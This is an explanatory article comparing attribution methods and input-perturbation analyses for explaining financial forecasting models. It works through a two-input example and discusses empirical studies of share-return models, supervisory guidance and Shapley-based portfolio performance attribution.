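# Attribution and input perturbation as explanations of financial forecasting models

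## What attribution and input perturbation each measure

Attribution and input perturbation are the two main ways of explaining how a financial forecasting model uses its inputs. Attribution gives each input a score meant to represent its share of the forecast or its influence on it. In input perturbation, also known as sensitivity analysis, an analyst changes one or more inputs by a stated amount, reruns the model and records the new forecast. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey in which feature importance and SHAP, an attribution method, were the most widely used techniques at financial firms. Both kinds of result tend to be presented as a ranking of inputs, and the rankings can differ for the same model on the same day even when neither contains an error.

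### The model, its owner and the uses of an explanation

A financial forecasting model uses data known at one date to predict a number for a later date. Its inputs, or features, might be past returns, trading volume, interest rates or a score for the tone of the day's news. Many features are included at several lags, where a lag is how far back in time a value comes from. A model that uses ten features from each of the last thirty trading days therefore has 300 inputs. The output may be tomorrow's return on a share, the chance that a currency rises this week, or inflation over the coming year. The horizon is how far ahead the model forecasts. *A Survey of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Financial Time Series Forecasting* (Arsenault, Wang and Patenaude, 2024) reviews work published between 2018 and June 2023 on series such as share prices, volatility and economic indicators. Some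 of the models it covers use news text as well as price history.

A linear regression on a handful of features needs no separate explanation, because each coefficient is the effect of one feature. A neural network with thousands of weights has no single weight that gives a feature's effect, so explaining it requires running a second procedure, such as attribution or input perturbation, on the trained model.

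The model owner is the person or firm that runs a forecasting model and answers for decisions based on it. The term has a more administrative meaning in *Guideline E-23* from Canada's banking supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI). There, the owner coordinates the model's development, deployment, monitoring and documentation, and the people who rely on the output may be someone else.

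Owners want explanations for several purposes. Before trusting a forecast, an owner may want to check that the model relies on inputs that make some economic sense. After a bad forecast, the owner wants to debug the model by finding the input responsible, perhaps a mistyped price or a feature that leaked information from after the forecast date. In stress testing, the owner wants to know what the model would forecast in cases that have not happened yet, such as if volatility doubled, or if the news feed failed and left the sentiment score at zero. Owners also use explanations when reporting to a board, a client, an auditor or a supervisor. Arsenault and colleagues point out that different users need different explanations. A portfolio manager deciding whether to act on one forecast wants to know what went into that forecast, while a developer deciding which features to keep wants their importance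 over the whole data set. They sensibly add that a long list of equally weighted features is of little use to a manager, and suggest grouping features under themes such as volatility and momentum.

Bank supervisors mostly ask for explanations without prescribing how to produce them. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that supervisors generally expect a firm to be able to explain the AI models it uses for critical activities, though few national authorities have issued specific guidance and much of that guidance leaves explainability implicit. For the United States they list SR 11-7, the 2011 model-risk guidance, which the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" as one practical way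 to assess a model's conceptual soundness when reviewing its theory is less practical. The new guidance is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, including an ordinary return-forecasting network. In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework for generative and agentic systems. OSFI's guideline, which takes effect on May 1, 2027, lets explainability requirements vary with a model's purpose, autonomy and possible effect on customers, and includes the level of explainability among the things an independent review may evaluate. The ECB (2025) wants the machine-learning models in banks' capital calculations to be adequately explainable and to perform well enough to justify their complexity.

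### Slopes and shares of credit

The differences between methods are easy to see in a model small enough to work by hand. The example used here forecasts a share's return, in percent, from two features, momentum m (how strongly the share has risen lately) and sentiment s (the tone of the news about it).

f(m, s) = min(m, 1) + m·s

The first term rises with momentum until m reaches 1, then stays flat. The second term makes news matter more for a share with more momentum. Today m = 2 and s = 0.5, so the forecast is 1 + 1 = 2 percent.

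Gradient saliency is the simplest attribution. The score of each input is the slope of the forecast at the current point,

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

where x stands for the whole list of inputs and xᵢ for one of them. (Some authors report the absolute value.) At today's inputs momentum is past its cap, so only the product term responds to it, and the slope is s = 0.5. The slope for sentiment is m = 2. Sentiment ranks first.

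That ranking depends on the units. If the news vendor quoted sentiment on a scale a hundred times larger, an otherwise identical model would have a sentiment slope of 0.02, and momentum would come first. Owners can get round this by dividing each feature by its own standard deviation before fitting the model. Another remedy is to multiply each slope by the value of the input, which makes the units cancel:

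xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

This is gradient times input. It gives 2 × 0.5 = 1 for momentum and 0.5 × 2 = 1 for sentiment. The two scores add up to the forecast only by coincidence. At m = 3, the forecast is 2.5, but the scores are 1.5 each and add up to 3. Both measures also miss the first term, which supplies half of today's forecast, because it has reached its cap and its slope is zero.

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed in 2017, gets round the cap by adding up slopes along a route instead of taking them at one point. The route starts at a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the features being absent or neutral, and runs in a straight line to the actual input. Arsenault and colleagues give the formula as

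IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. Take the baseline (0, 0). Along the line, m = 2α and s = 0.5α. The slope for momentum is 1 + 0.5α on the first half of the route, before m reaches the cap, and 0.5α on the second half. Its average is 0.75, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives momentum a score of 1.5. The slope for sentiment is 2α, which averages 1, and over a distance of 0.5 that gives sentiment 0.5.

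The scores add to 2, which is the forecast minus the baseline forecast. This property is called completeness. Integrated gradients satisfies it for any baseline, provided the model has slopes almost everywhere along the route and makes no sudden jumps. An owner can describe the scores as shares of the forecast difference only because they add up to it. Software approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred steps, so a gap between the total and the forecast difference suggests that the steps are too coarse.

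Shapley values arrive at a complete division by a different calculation. Lloyd Shapley devised them in the 1950s for dividing the winnings of a coalition among its members. With n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in the subset, and v(S) is the forecast when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. The factorials make the result an average over all the orders in which the inputs could join. With two inputs, there are two orders. If momentum joins first, it raises the forecast from 0 to 1, and sentiment then adds another 1. If sentiment joins first, it adds nothing, because m·s is zero while m is zero, and momentum then adds 2. Averaging over the two orders gives momentum 1.5 and sentiment 0.5.

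These numbers match those from integrated gradients. The two methods agree here because the model's only interaction is a plain product, which both split evenly when the baseline is zero. If the second term were m²·s, integrated gradients would attribute two thirds of it to momentum, while Shapley values would attribute half.

If the owner instead measures from (1, 0), a share with ordinary momentum and no news, the baseline forecast is 1, which leaves 1 to divide. The capped term is the same at both ends of the route, so it cancels. In the Shapley calculation, momentum adds nothing if it joins first and 0.5 if it joins second, an average of 0.25. Sentiment adds 0.5 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, an average of 0.75. Integrated gradients again gives the same pair. Changing the baseline has raised sentiment's credit from one quarter of the total to three quarters, with the same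 model and the same day's data.

The right baseline depends on the question. The scores from zero explain why the forecast is 2 when a share with no momentum and no news would get 0. The scores from (1, 0) explain why it is 2 when a more typical share would get 1. Both questions are reasonable, and an attribution is hard to interpret without its baseline. For financial series, Arsenault and colleagues describe a baseline that averages the most recent data points, which suits an owner who wants to know why today differs from the recent past.

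Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into general use for machine learning in 2017 with SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations. SHAP software commonly replaces the single baseline with a background sample of observations and averages the results. With a background made up of (0, 0) and (1, 0), momentum would get 0.875 and sentiment 0.625, which add up to the forecast minus the average background forecast of 0.5. The amount of computation grows fast with the number of inputs because the exact formula covers every subset of them. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so most programs approximate the values.

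There are also two ways to fill in the missing inputs. The interventional version draws them from the background sample regardless of the inputs already present, which can produce off-manifold inputs, combinations of values that never occur in the data. The conditional version draws them from observations that resemble the inputs already present. Hadji Misheva and Osterrieder (2023), in *A Hypothesis on Good Practices for AI-based Systems for Financial Time Series*, write that both versions assume independent features. That seems too strong, because the assumption comes from the shortcuts that programs use to estimate the conditional version, not from its definition. But the conditional version can give credit to an input the model doesn't use. If a model uses only momentum, and sentiment always equals momentum in the data, sentiment gets half the credit.

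LIME is another method that often appears alongside SHAP. As Hadji Misheva and Osterrieder describe it, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of one input, collects the model's forecasts for them, and fits a simpler model, usually linear, to the results. The simpler model's coefficients are the explanation.

### Changing the inputs and reading the forecast

In a perturbation the owner picks an altered input x̃ and records

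Δ = f(x̃) − f(x)

The methods differ only in how x̃ comes about.

Ablation replaces an input with a fixed value, such as zero or the feature's average. Setting only momentum to zero lowers the forecast from 2 to 0, and setting only sentiment to zero lowers it from 2 to 1. The two effects add up to 3, more than the forecast itself, because the product term needs both inputs, so it disappears in both trials and is counted twice. Both numbers are correct, but if an owner presented them as shares of the forecast, the shares would add up to 150 percent.

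Permutation needs a data set. The owner shuffles one feature's values across the observations, leaves the other features unchanged, and records how much the forecasts change or, more commonly, how much the forecast error grows. Suppose the data set contains one other day, again with m = 2 but with s = −0.5, so that the forecast is 1 − 1 = 0. Shuffling momentum swaps one 2 for another and changes nothing. Swapping the two sentiment scores swaps the two forecasts, so each changes by 2. Momentum therefore gets an importance of zero because it did not vary in this sample, even though the model's forecast falls to zero without it. When the owner records forecast error instead, the measure also depends on realised returns, and a feature with a large effect on the forecasts can score zero or less if that effect did not make them more accurate.

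A third option is to add random noise ε to the input many times. The owner then reports the average size of the change, the mean of |f(x + ε) − f(x)|, or the spread of the forecasts. With very small noise, the results are roughly what the slopes give. With larger noise, the results also depend on bends in the model. If momentum moves up or down by 1.5 with equal chance, the forecast is either 2.75 or 0.75. The average forecast is then 1.75, lower than today's 2, even though the noise averages zero.

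A finite shock, a single change of a definite size, is the form of perturbation closest to a stress test. Cutting momentum from 2 to 0.5 gives an output of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, a fall of 1.25. The slope of 0.5 at m = 2 would imply a fall of only 0.75 over that distance. That slope holds down to m = 1, but below that point the first term also falls and the slope becomes 1.5, which can't be inferred from the slope at m = 2.

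Stress scenarios usually move several inputs together, and the model's owner has to run the joint scenario to find its effect, because the separate effects are a poor guide to it. Cutting momentum to 0.5 lowers the forecast by 1.25, and changing sentiment to −0.5 lowers it by 2. Doing both lowers it by only 1.75, to 0.25, which is less than the sentiment change does alone, because bad news matters less in this model for a share that has stopped rising.

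### Reading the numbers side by side

| Calculation | Momentum | Sentiment | What the numbers measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.5 | 2 | Change in the forecast per unit, for very small moves from today's inputs |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 1 | The fall to expect at zero if today's slope held all the way down |
| Ablation to zero | 2 | 1 | The actual fall if that input alone were zero |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values from (0, 0) | 1.5 | 0.5 | A division of the gap between today's forecast and the forecast at zero |
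| Integrated gradients or Shapley values from (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.75 | A division of the gap between today's forecast and that of a share with m = 1 and no news |
| Permutation over two days | 0 | 2 | Average size of the change when the feature's values trade places |
| Cut in momentum to 0.5 | 1.25 | unchanged | The fall in that one scenario |

Every entry is arithmetically correct, so an owner can go wrong only by using the wrong entry for the question. If the news feed goes dead and sentiment sticks at zero, the forecast falls by 1, which is the ablation figure. An owner who mistook the Shapley value from the zero baseline for this effect would expect a fall of 0.5. The Shapley value is lower because it averages over a case in which momentum is also absent, whereas momentum is still present when the feed fails. For a trader worried about a slightly worse headline this afternoon, the slope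 is the right measure. For a client who asks why this share has a better forecast than an ordinary one, the division from (1, 0) is probably the best answer, and the ablation figures would be confusing.

These problems don't arise in a linear model. If the forecast were a·m + b·s, the ablation effects, integrated gradients and Shapley values from a common baseline would all be equal, and multiplying an input's slope by the size of a shock would give the shock's exact effect. The methods' results differ where a slope changes, as at the cap, or where the effect of one input depends on another, and owners buy complicated models for these features.

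### Where the two families overlap

The line between attribution and perturbation is not sharp. Arsenault and colleagues group methods by how they work. Their propagation group, which includes integrated gradients, follows information through a neural network. Their perturbation group, which includes SHAP and LIME, alters inputs and compares forecasts. This describes the computation fairly, since a Shapley value is calculated entirely from differences between forecasts at altered inputs. For an owner, it is more useful to group methods by their output. SHAP and LIME report scores for the inputs, but none of the individual forecasts used to calculate them. A sensitivity analysis reports forecasts at changed inputs, each of which the owner can rerun and confirm. Grouped this way, SHAP and LIME are attributions, while ablation and permutation are perturbations. Ablation and permutation are borderline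 cases, though, because authors often rank inputs by the effects these methods measure and call the ranking importance.

The method of computing an explanation still matters in practice, because slopes require access to the inside of the model, while anyone who can run a model can perturb its inputs. Slopes are also useless for decision trees, whose forecasts move in steps and have a slope of zero almost everywhere. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that under the old US guidance, a bank that bought a model from a vendor and could not see inside it might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis and on comparison with other models.

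Either kind of result can be local, explaining one forecast such as today's 2 percent, or global, explaining the model's behaviour over a whole data set. The usual way to get a global explanation from an attribution is to average the local scores, but positive and negative scores can cancel. On the second day, when sentiment was −0.5, the Shapley values from the zero baseline are 0.5 for momentum and −0.5 for sentiment. Sentiment's scores over the two days, 0.5 and −0.5, average to zero, which wrongly suggests that the model ignored the news. Global SHAP charts normally avoid this by averaging absolute sizes, which here gives 0.5 for sentiment and 1 for momentum. Permutation is always global, and over the same two days it ranked sentiment first and gave momentum no importance.

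### Faithfulness and stability

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what the model computes, even if the model is wrong about the market. Arsenault and colleagues describe a network for forecasting share returns whose developers scored its inputs by layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that assigns credit by working backwards through the network from the output. The scores gave a large role to the value factor, a measure of how cheap a share is, while rank correlations gave it a small one. Their survey concludes that this mismatch neither confirms nor refutes the scores. A network may rely heavily on an input that has little relation to returns by itself, and a faithful explanation would have to show that reliance. An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful, since it may match what a portfolio manager already believes and still misdescribe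 the model. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list inaccuracy among the known limits of explanation methods, and add that no universally accepted metric exists for judging whether an explanation is correct. Researchers instead use partial tests, such as removing the inputs with the highest scores and checking whether the forecast changes.

Stability is how little an explanation changes after a small change that should not matter, such as a slightly different input or sample, a new random seed, or a refit of the model on nearly the same data. Hadji Misheva and Osterrieder describe the basic requirement as similar cases having similar explanations, and note that nobody had tried the existing measures of stability on financial data. Stability matters to an owner who reports the drivers of a forecast every month.

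A method can have either property without the other. If sentiment stays at 0.5 while momentum rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the forecast rises only from 1.485 to 1.505, and the Shapley values computed from a zero baseline also barely change. But the slope for momentum drops from 1.5 to 0.5. The slope is exactly right on both sides of the cap, but an owner who reported it daily would have to explain why momentum had lost two thirds of its influence overnight. A report that gave each feature half the credit every day would avoid this problem because it would never change, but it would be unrelated to the model.

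## US share returns: two importance measures that agree

Slopes and ablation put momentum and sentiment in opposite orders in the two-input model, but two measures built on the same calculations ranked the inputs in nearly the same order in a study of American share returns. That study, *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), compared thirteen forecasting models, from linear regression to a neural network with five hidden layers, on almost 30,000 shares between March 1957 and December 2016. The working paper (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2018) has the full rankings in an appendix.

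### The data and the size of the predictable part

Each model forecasts a share's return over the next month, minus the Treasury-bill rate. The inputs start from 94 company characteristics, such as market value, trading volume, past returns and earnings relative to price. Eight macroeconomic predictors, which are the same for every share in a given month, describe the market and the economy. The models use each characteristic by itself and multiplied by each of the eight predictors, which makes 846 inputs. Adding 74 industry indicators brings the total to 920.

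Gu and colleagues trained the first version of each model on 1957 to 1974, chose its settings on 1975 to 1986, and forecast the returns of 1987. They then refitted once a year, adding a year to the training sample and moving the twelve-year window for settings forward, until they had forecasts for all thirty years to 2016. They measured accuracy on those thirty years with

R² = 1 − Σ(r − r̂)² / Σr²

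where r is the actual return and r̂ the forecast. A model that forecast zero for every share in every month would score zero.

Linear regression on all 920 inputs scored −3.46 percent, much worse than forecasting zero. The elastic net, a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients and sets many to zero, reached 0.11 percent. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached 0.33 percent. The networks scored between 0.33 and 0.40 percent, and the best had three layers. If monthly returns are typically 15 percent in size, a score of 0.4 percent reduces the typical error to about 14.97 percent. That can still be worth money to an investor who holds thousands of shares. The importance scores in this study add up to 100 percent for every model, regardless of how well it forecasts.

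### Setting a predictor to zero and squaring its slope

The first measure is ablation, scored by accuracy. Gu and colleagues set one predictor to zero for every share and month in the training sample, left the fitted model as it was, and recorded how far R² fell. They describe the calculation in words, and *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025), which applies the same measure to electricity markets, defines it more formally. With K training samples (here 30, one for each refit), the score of predictor j is

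VIⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ ( R²ₖ − R²ₖ with zⱼ = 0 )

Gu and colleagues then divide each score by the total for the model, so that the scores sum to one.

The second measure, which Dimopoulos and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 1995, is the sum of squared partial derivatives:

SSDⱼ = Σᵢ,ₜ ( ∂g(z)/∂zⱼ )²

where g is the model and the sum runs over every share i and month t in the training sample. This is gradient saliency, squared so that opposite signs don't cancel, and added up over the whole panel of shares and months.

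The correlation between the two sets of scores within a model ranged from 84.0 percent for the one-layer network to 97.7 percent for the random forest. When Gu and colleagues pooled the ranks across models, the same seven characteristics ranked highest on both measures. Last month's return led both lists, followed by market value, and the other five were twelve-month momentum, the change in momentum, the highest recent daily return, industry momentum and volatility. The lists differed more further down, where growth in assets ranked 11th by zeroing and 22nd by squared slopes, and an increase in research spending ranked 25th and 47th.

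The forest's 97.7 percent is not a comparison with slopes at all. Trees have no useful slopes, so for the forest and the boosted trees (shallow trees fitted one after another to the remaining errors) Gu and colleagues substituted mean decrease in impurity. The impurity H of a group of observations is the average squared distance of their returns from the group's mean. When a tree splits group C into L and R, the predictor that it splits on gets credit for the improvement:

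H(C) − (|L|/|C|)·H(L) − (|R|/|C|)·H(R)

Impurity and R² are both built from squared errors on the training data, so their close agreement isn't surprising. The one-layer network's 84.0 percent correlation is more informative because it compares two different measures, slopes and zeroing. At that correlation, about 30 percent of the variation in one set of scores is unexplained by the other.

These are also ordinary Pearson correlations, which depend mostly on the largest scores. Suppose one of 94 predictors held half the total importance on both measures, and the other 93 had scores between zero and twice their average, in unrelated orders on the two measures. The correlation would still be above 99 percent. This matters most for the linear models, where Gu and colleagues found importance highly skewed toward momentum and reversal (the tendency of last month's winners to fall back). The trees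 and networks used a wider set of characteristics.

Other methods can also agree on the top predictors. *How well do machine learning models in finance work* (2025) used permutation, SHAP and LIME on a market with a short data history, and all three identified 36-month momentum as the key predictor. *Significance of predictors* (2026) used SHAP and found more predictive power in momentum and trading-based features. But the leading predictor varies between data sets. In the pooled zeroing ranks of Gu and colleagues, 36-month momentum came only 16th.

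### Why agreement was likely over the panel, and what it means for one share

Much of the agreement probably comes from how Gu and colleagues prepared the data. Every month they ranked the shares on each characteristic and scaled the ranks from −1 to 1. This puts the characteristics on the same scale and makes zero the middle rank, so setting market value to zero gives each company the median size that month. If market value were in dollars, setting it to zero would treat each company as worthless.

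In a linear model fitted by least squares, ranking makes the two measures almost the same thing. Leave aside the products with macroeconomic predictors and let bⱼ be the coefficient of characteristic j. Setting zⱼ to zero adds bⱼzⱼ to each forecast error e, so the sum of squared errors rises by

2bⱼ Σe·zⱼ + bⱼ² Σzⱼ²

Least squares makes the first term zero on the training data. With N observations spread evenly from −1 to 1, Σzⱼ² is about N/3 for every characteristic, so the rise is about bⱼ²N/3. The slope is bⱼ everywhere, so the sum of squared slopes is bⱼ²N. One measure is therefore a fixed multiple of the other, and their correlation is 100 percent. Shrinkage, as in the elastic net, should change this proportion more than it changes the ranking of the characteristics. Missing data also change the proportion, because Gu and colleagues filled gaps with the month's median, which makes Σzⱼ²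 smaller for characteristics with many gaps.

The use of training data for both measures also matters to their agreement. Only the fall in R², not the squared slopes, depends on actual returns. But a model fitted to a sample has errors that are nearly unrelated to its inputs in that sample, so any input with steep slopes will also appear to improve accuracy there. On later data, a steep slope might make the forecasts worse, and the measures could then disagree. Jo and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking Variable Importance in Machine Learning*, found in-sample importance a poor guide to which characteristics add economic value.

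Averaging also helps the two measures agree, even when the model is not linear. If the owner of the two-input model ranks momentum and sentiment in this way, and the two are unrelated across shares, momentum never passes its cap and the model becomes m + m·s. The squared slopes average 4/3 for momentum and 1/3 for sentiment. Setting momentum to zero changes the forecasts by an average squared amount of 4/9, and setting sentiment to zero changes them by 1/9. If the forecast errors are unrelated to the inputs, the falls in R² have the same 4-to-1 ratio. Both measures therefore give momentum 80 percent of the importance.

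One share in this panel has m = 0.8, s = −0.4 and a forecast of 0.48. The slope is 0.6 for momentum and 0.8 for sentiment, which ranks sentiment first. Setting momentum to zero lowers the forecast by 0.48, while setting sentiment to zero raises it by 0.32, which ranks momentum first. The two measures disagree about this share although they agree perfectly about the panel, and neither gives the share a split close to 80 to 20.

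The agreement in the American data therefore supports a claim about the models' general behaviour. A model's owner who wants to know which data feeds to check most carefully could get much the same short list from either measure. The agreement is not evidence about why a model forecast 2 percent for a particular company this month, because neither set of scores is specific to a company. Both measures also ignore direction, so a high score doesn't show whether a characteristic raised or lowered the forecast.

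Interactions between inputs make this a practical difficulty. Gu and colleagues varied pairs of inputs in the three-layer network while holding the others at their medians. The reversal effect was strongest among small companies. Among large ones, it appeared mainly when the previous month's return was positive. Last month's return may therefore hardly change the forecast for a large company whose shares have just fallen, even though it is the top-ranked predictor in the study.

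### Placebo predictors and yearly refits

Gu and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant inputs could score highly. They simulated five placebo characteristics that persisted from month to month, as real ones do, but had no connection with future returns, and refitted the models with these included. Of the 100 inputs (94 characteristics, an industry code and the five placebos), the placebos ranked 2nd, 3rd, 5th, 10th and 20th from the bottom by the zeroing measure. This is good evidence that the models did not rely on noise, since in-sample zeroing would have given the placebos high scores if they had. Fifteen real inputs scored below the highest-scoring placebo, which suggests that an owner has little reason to take the order of those inputs seriously.

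A placebo unrelated to everything is an easy case, however. In a separate simulation, Gu and colleagues generated returns from only three of 200 inputs and made three others redundant but correlated with those three. The three-layer network gave the true drivers about 25, 28 and 25 percent of the importance. The correlated inputs got between 3 and 5 percent each, and the rest averaged 0.06 percent. The scores separated signal from pure noise very well, but they gave some importance to inputs that had no part in producing the returns.

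The rankings were steady over the 30 yearly refits, at least for the top third of characteristics. Gu and colleagues say this holds for every model and show it for the three-layer network. Overlapping data account for some of this steadiness, because each refit keeps all the earlier training data, at least 18 years of it, and adds one year. Each network's forecast is also an average over several random seeds, which hides some of the variation that someone training a single network would see. The twelve years before each forecast are used to choose settings, so the last training sample ends in 2003 and the scores include no returns from the 2008 financial crisis.

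### Equal accuracy with different macroeconomic inputs

The two measures agree when applied to the same model, but different models rely on different macroeconomic predictors. The scores below come from the zeroing measure and add up to 100 percent across the eight predictors in each model.

| | Elastic net | Random forest | One-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly out-of-sample R² (%) | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
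| Default spread | 42.13 | 24.37 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Market-wide book-to-market ratio | 33.95 | 10.94 | 28.57 | 27.92 |
| Treasury-bill rate | 13.29 | 11.98 | 17.18 | 17.76 |
| Earnings-price ratio | 3.27 | 6.27 | 8.86 | 7.34 |
| Variance of market returns | 3.26 | 10.82 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Dividend-price ratio | 2.49 | 5.80 | 15.57 | 14.84 |
| Net share issuance | 1.30 | 13.02 | 18.37 | 20.15 |
| Term spread | 0.31 | 16.81 | 10.79 | 10.91 |

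The default spread, the extra yield on lower-rated corporate bonds, accounts for 42 percent of the importance in the elastic net and at most 0.12 percent in any of the five networks. The elastic net is less accurate, however, so a better comparison is between the random forest and the one-layer network, which have the same R² to two decimals. The default spread is the most important macroeconomic predictor in the forest and the least important in the network. An owner could therefore replace one model with the other without losing accuracy, but would have to change the explanation given to the board.

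Gu and colleagues write that the book-to-market ratio is a critical predictor in all the models. This doesn't fit the forest well, where the ratio ranks fifth of eight and has less than the 12.5 percent an equal split would give it. Gu and colleagues also contrast linear models, which favour bond-market variables, with trees and networks. But the default spread ranks first in both kinds of tree model, as it does in the elastic net, so on this predictor the networks differ from all the other models.

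One possible reason is overlap among the predictors. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a simulation study, distinguishes the value of a variable used alone from its conditional importance, the value it adds once all the others are known. An informative variable can have a conditional importance close to zero if the others carry the same information. A network could get its information about credit conditions from interest rates and share issuance, and a forest could get it from the default spread. Zeroing leaves the fitted model unchanged, so it would then show which of these predictors each model happened to use. The predictors are also hard to tell apart in the data because they vary only over time. Eighteen years of training data contain hundreds of thousands of share returns but only about 200 values of the default spread.

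The models may also have learned different things. Gu and colleagues found that combining all the methods raised R² to 0.43 percent, higher than any single model's, which would not happen if the forecasts were identical.

Setting a predictor to zero is a less secure measure of importance for the eight macroeconomic predictors than for the company characteristics. Gu and colleagues describe ranking values into the range from −1 to 1 only for the characteristics. If the macroeconomic series kept their original units, zero would be atypical for some of them, and the default spread would never have been zero in the sample. Gu and colleagues also report no squared slopes for these predictors to compare with the zeroing scores.

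## Portfolios and inflation: importance to the forecast and value to its user

The two importance measures that Gu, Kelly and Xiu used show how heavily a model relies on an input when forecasting its training data, but not whether the input made later forecasts more accurate or profitable. An input can strongly affect the forecasts and make them less accurate, or it can make them more accurate without earning the user any money. Explaining why a forecast succeeded requires the outcome, in addition to the model and inputs needed to explain the forecast itself.

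*The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Shapley-based portfolio performance contribution (SPPC), which divides a portfolio's financial performance among the inputs of the model that chose its shares.

### From a forecast to a performance measure

Suppose the owner of the two-input model uses it to choose between two shares. The owner buys the one with the higher forecast and shorts the other, which means borrowing and selling it in the hope that its price falls. Share A has m = 1 and s = −0.5, and share B has m = 0.5 and s = 1. Over the next month, A returns 3 percent and B returns 1 percent. The table gives the forecasts and the trade for each set of inputs, with missing inputs set to zero.

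| Inputs in use | Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Trade | Result (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Momentum only | 1 | 0.5 | Buy A, short B | +2 |
| Sentiment only | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |
| Both | 0.5 | 1 | Buy B, short A | −2 |

In the forecasts, momentum has a Shapley value of 0.75 for both shares, while sentiment has a value of −0.25 for share A and 0.25 for share B. Judged by absolute value, momentum is three times as important as sentiment.

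The Shapley values of the trade are very different. If momentum is added first, it contributes 2, and sentiment then contributes −4. If sentiment is added first, it contributes 0, and momentum then contributes −2. Momentum averages 0 and sentiment −2. Sentiment is therefore assigned the whole loss, despite its smaller part in both forecasts, because the trade depended only on which forecast was higher and sentiment reversed the order.

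Goulet Coulombe and colleagues do this calculation for thousands of shares over hundreds of months. They put the inputs in a random order and add them one at a time. At each stage they fill in the inputs that have not yet joined with values from the training sample, and average the resulting forecasts. This is the interventional version of Shapley values, and it never refits the model. They then apply the trading rule to the forecasts for all the shares together, since the weight of one share depends on the forecasts for the others. Multiplying the weights by the actual returns gives the portfolio's return for that month. Repeating this for every month gives a series of returns, from which they compute the performance measure. The contribution of input p is

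SPPCₚ = average over orders of [ M(R(B ∪ {p})) − M(R(B)) ]

where B is the set of inputs ahead of p in the order, R(B) is the series of portfolio returns with only those inputs in use, and M is the performance measure. M has to cover the whole series because a measure such as the Sharpe ratio, the average return above cash divided by its volatility, is not a sum of monthly pieces.

The calculation also needs a baseline portfolio, because without any inputs the owner has no forecasts to trade on. Goulet Coulombe and colleagues use the whole US share market, so the contributions add up exactly to the portfolio's performance minus the market's.

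### Contributions to a portfolio from 1973 to 2021

The model is XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees. Its inputs are 207 company characteristics. Like Gu and colleagues, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues ranked these from −1 to 1 each month. They also sorted them into 20 groups. They refitted the model every month from January 1973 to December 2021, using the previous 156 months of data. The model predicts which fifth of the market each share will fall into by next month's return. The portfolio buys the shares predicted to be in the top fifth and shorts those predicted to be in the bottom fifth, weighted by company size.

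The portfolio earned 22.58 percent a year with a volatility of 12.53 percent, for a Sharpe ratio of 1.80, compared with 0.47 for the market. These returns are before trading costs, which would be considerable for a portfolio that can change every month. A second version of the model, which forecast the return itself from the same data, had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.71. The contributions therefore explain one unusually successful model and are weaker evidence about which characteristics predict returns in general.

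Four groups accounted for 0.86 of the 1.33 gain in the Sharpe ratio, or 65 percent. Risk, which includes beta and the volatility of a share's returns, contributed 0.35. Earnings contributed 0.20, Seasonal momentum (returns in the same months of earlier years) 0.16, and Momentum 0.15. Three groups lowered the ratio: Reversal by 0.03, Sales by 0.04, and Ownership, which includes short interest and institutional holdings, by 0.06.

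Each group's contribution depends on the measure. Momentum added 4.50 percentage points to the average return, almost as much as Risk, but it ranked fourth on the Sharpe ratio because it also raised volatility by 2.34 points. Volume lowered the return by 0.70 points but slightly raised the Sharpe ratio because it also lowered volatility. Reversal's usefulness depends on the portfolio's purpose, since it lowered the average return by 1.66 points but added 1.46 points to one version of alpha, the return left over after allowing for exposure to known factors.

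The contributions to the Sharpe ratio also depend on the period. From 1973 to 2002 the portfolio's Sharpe ratio was 2.38, of which Risk contributed 0.60 and Momentum 0.27. From 2003 to 2021 it was 0.95, compared with 0.77 for the market, and Risk contributed 0.04 and Momentum −0.08. Reversal's contribution fell from slightly positive to −0.13, the worst of the 20. In rolling 60-month windows, Risk and Momentum often made large negative contributions after the early 2000s, while Earnings and Seasonal momentum were more consistently positive.

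The decline is probably real, since a drop from 2.38 to 0.95 is too large to be chance. But the later contributions are hard to interpret individually, because a Sharpe ratio measured over 19 years has a standard error of roughly 1/√19, or 0.23, and the contributions of all 20 groups add up to only 0.18. Risk and Momentum still added 1.35 and 1.03 points to alpha in a six-factor model during those years, so they had not become harmful on every measure.

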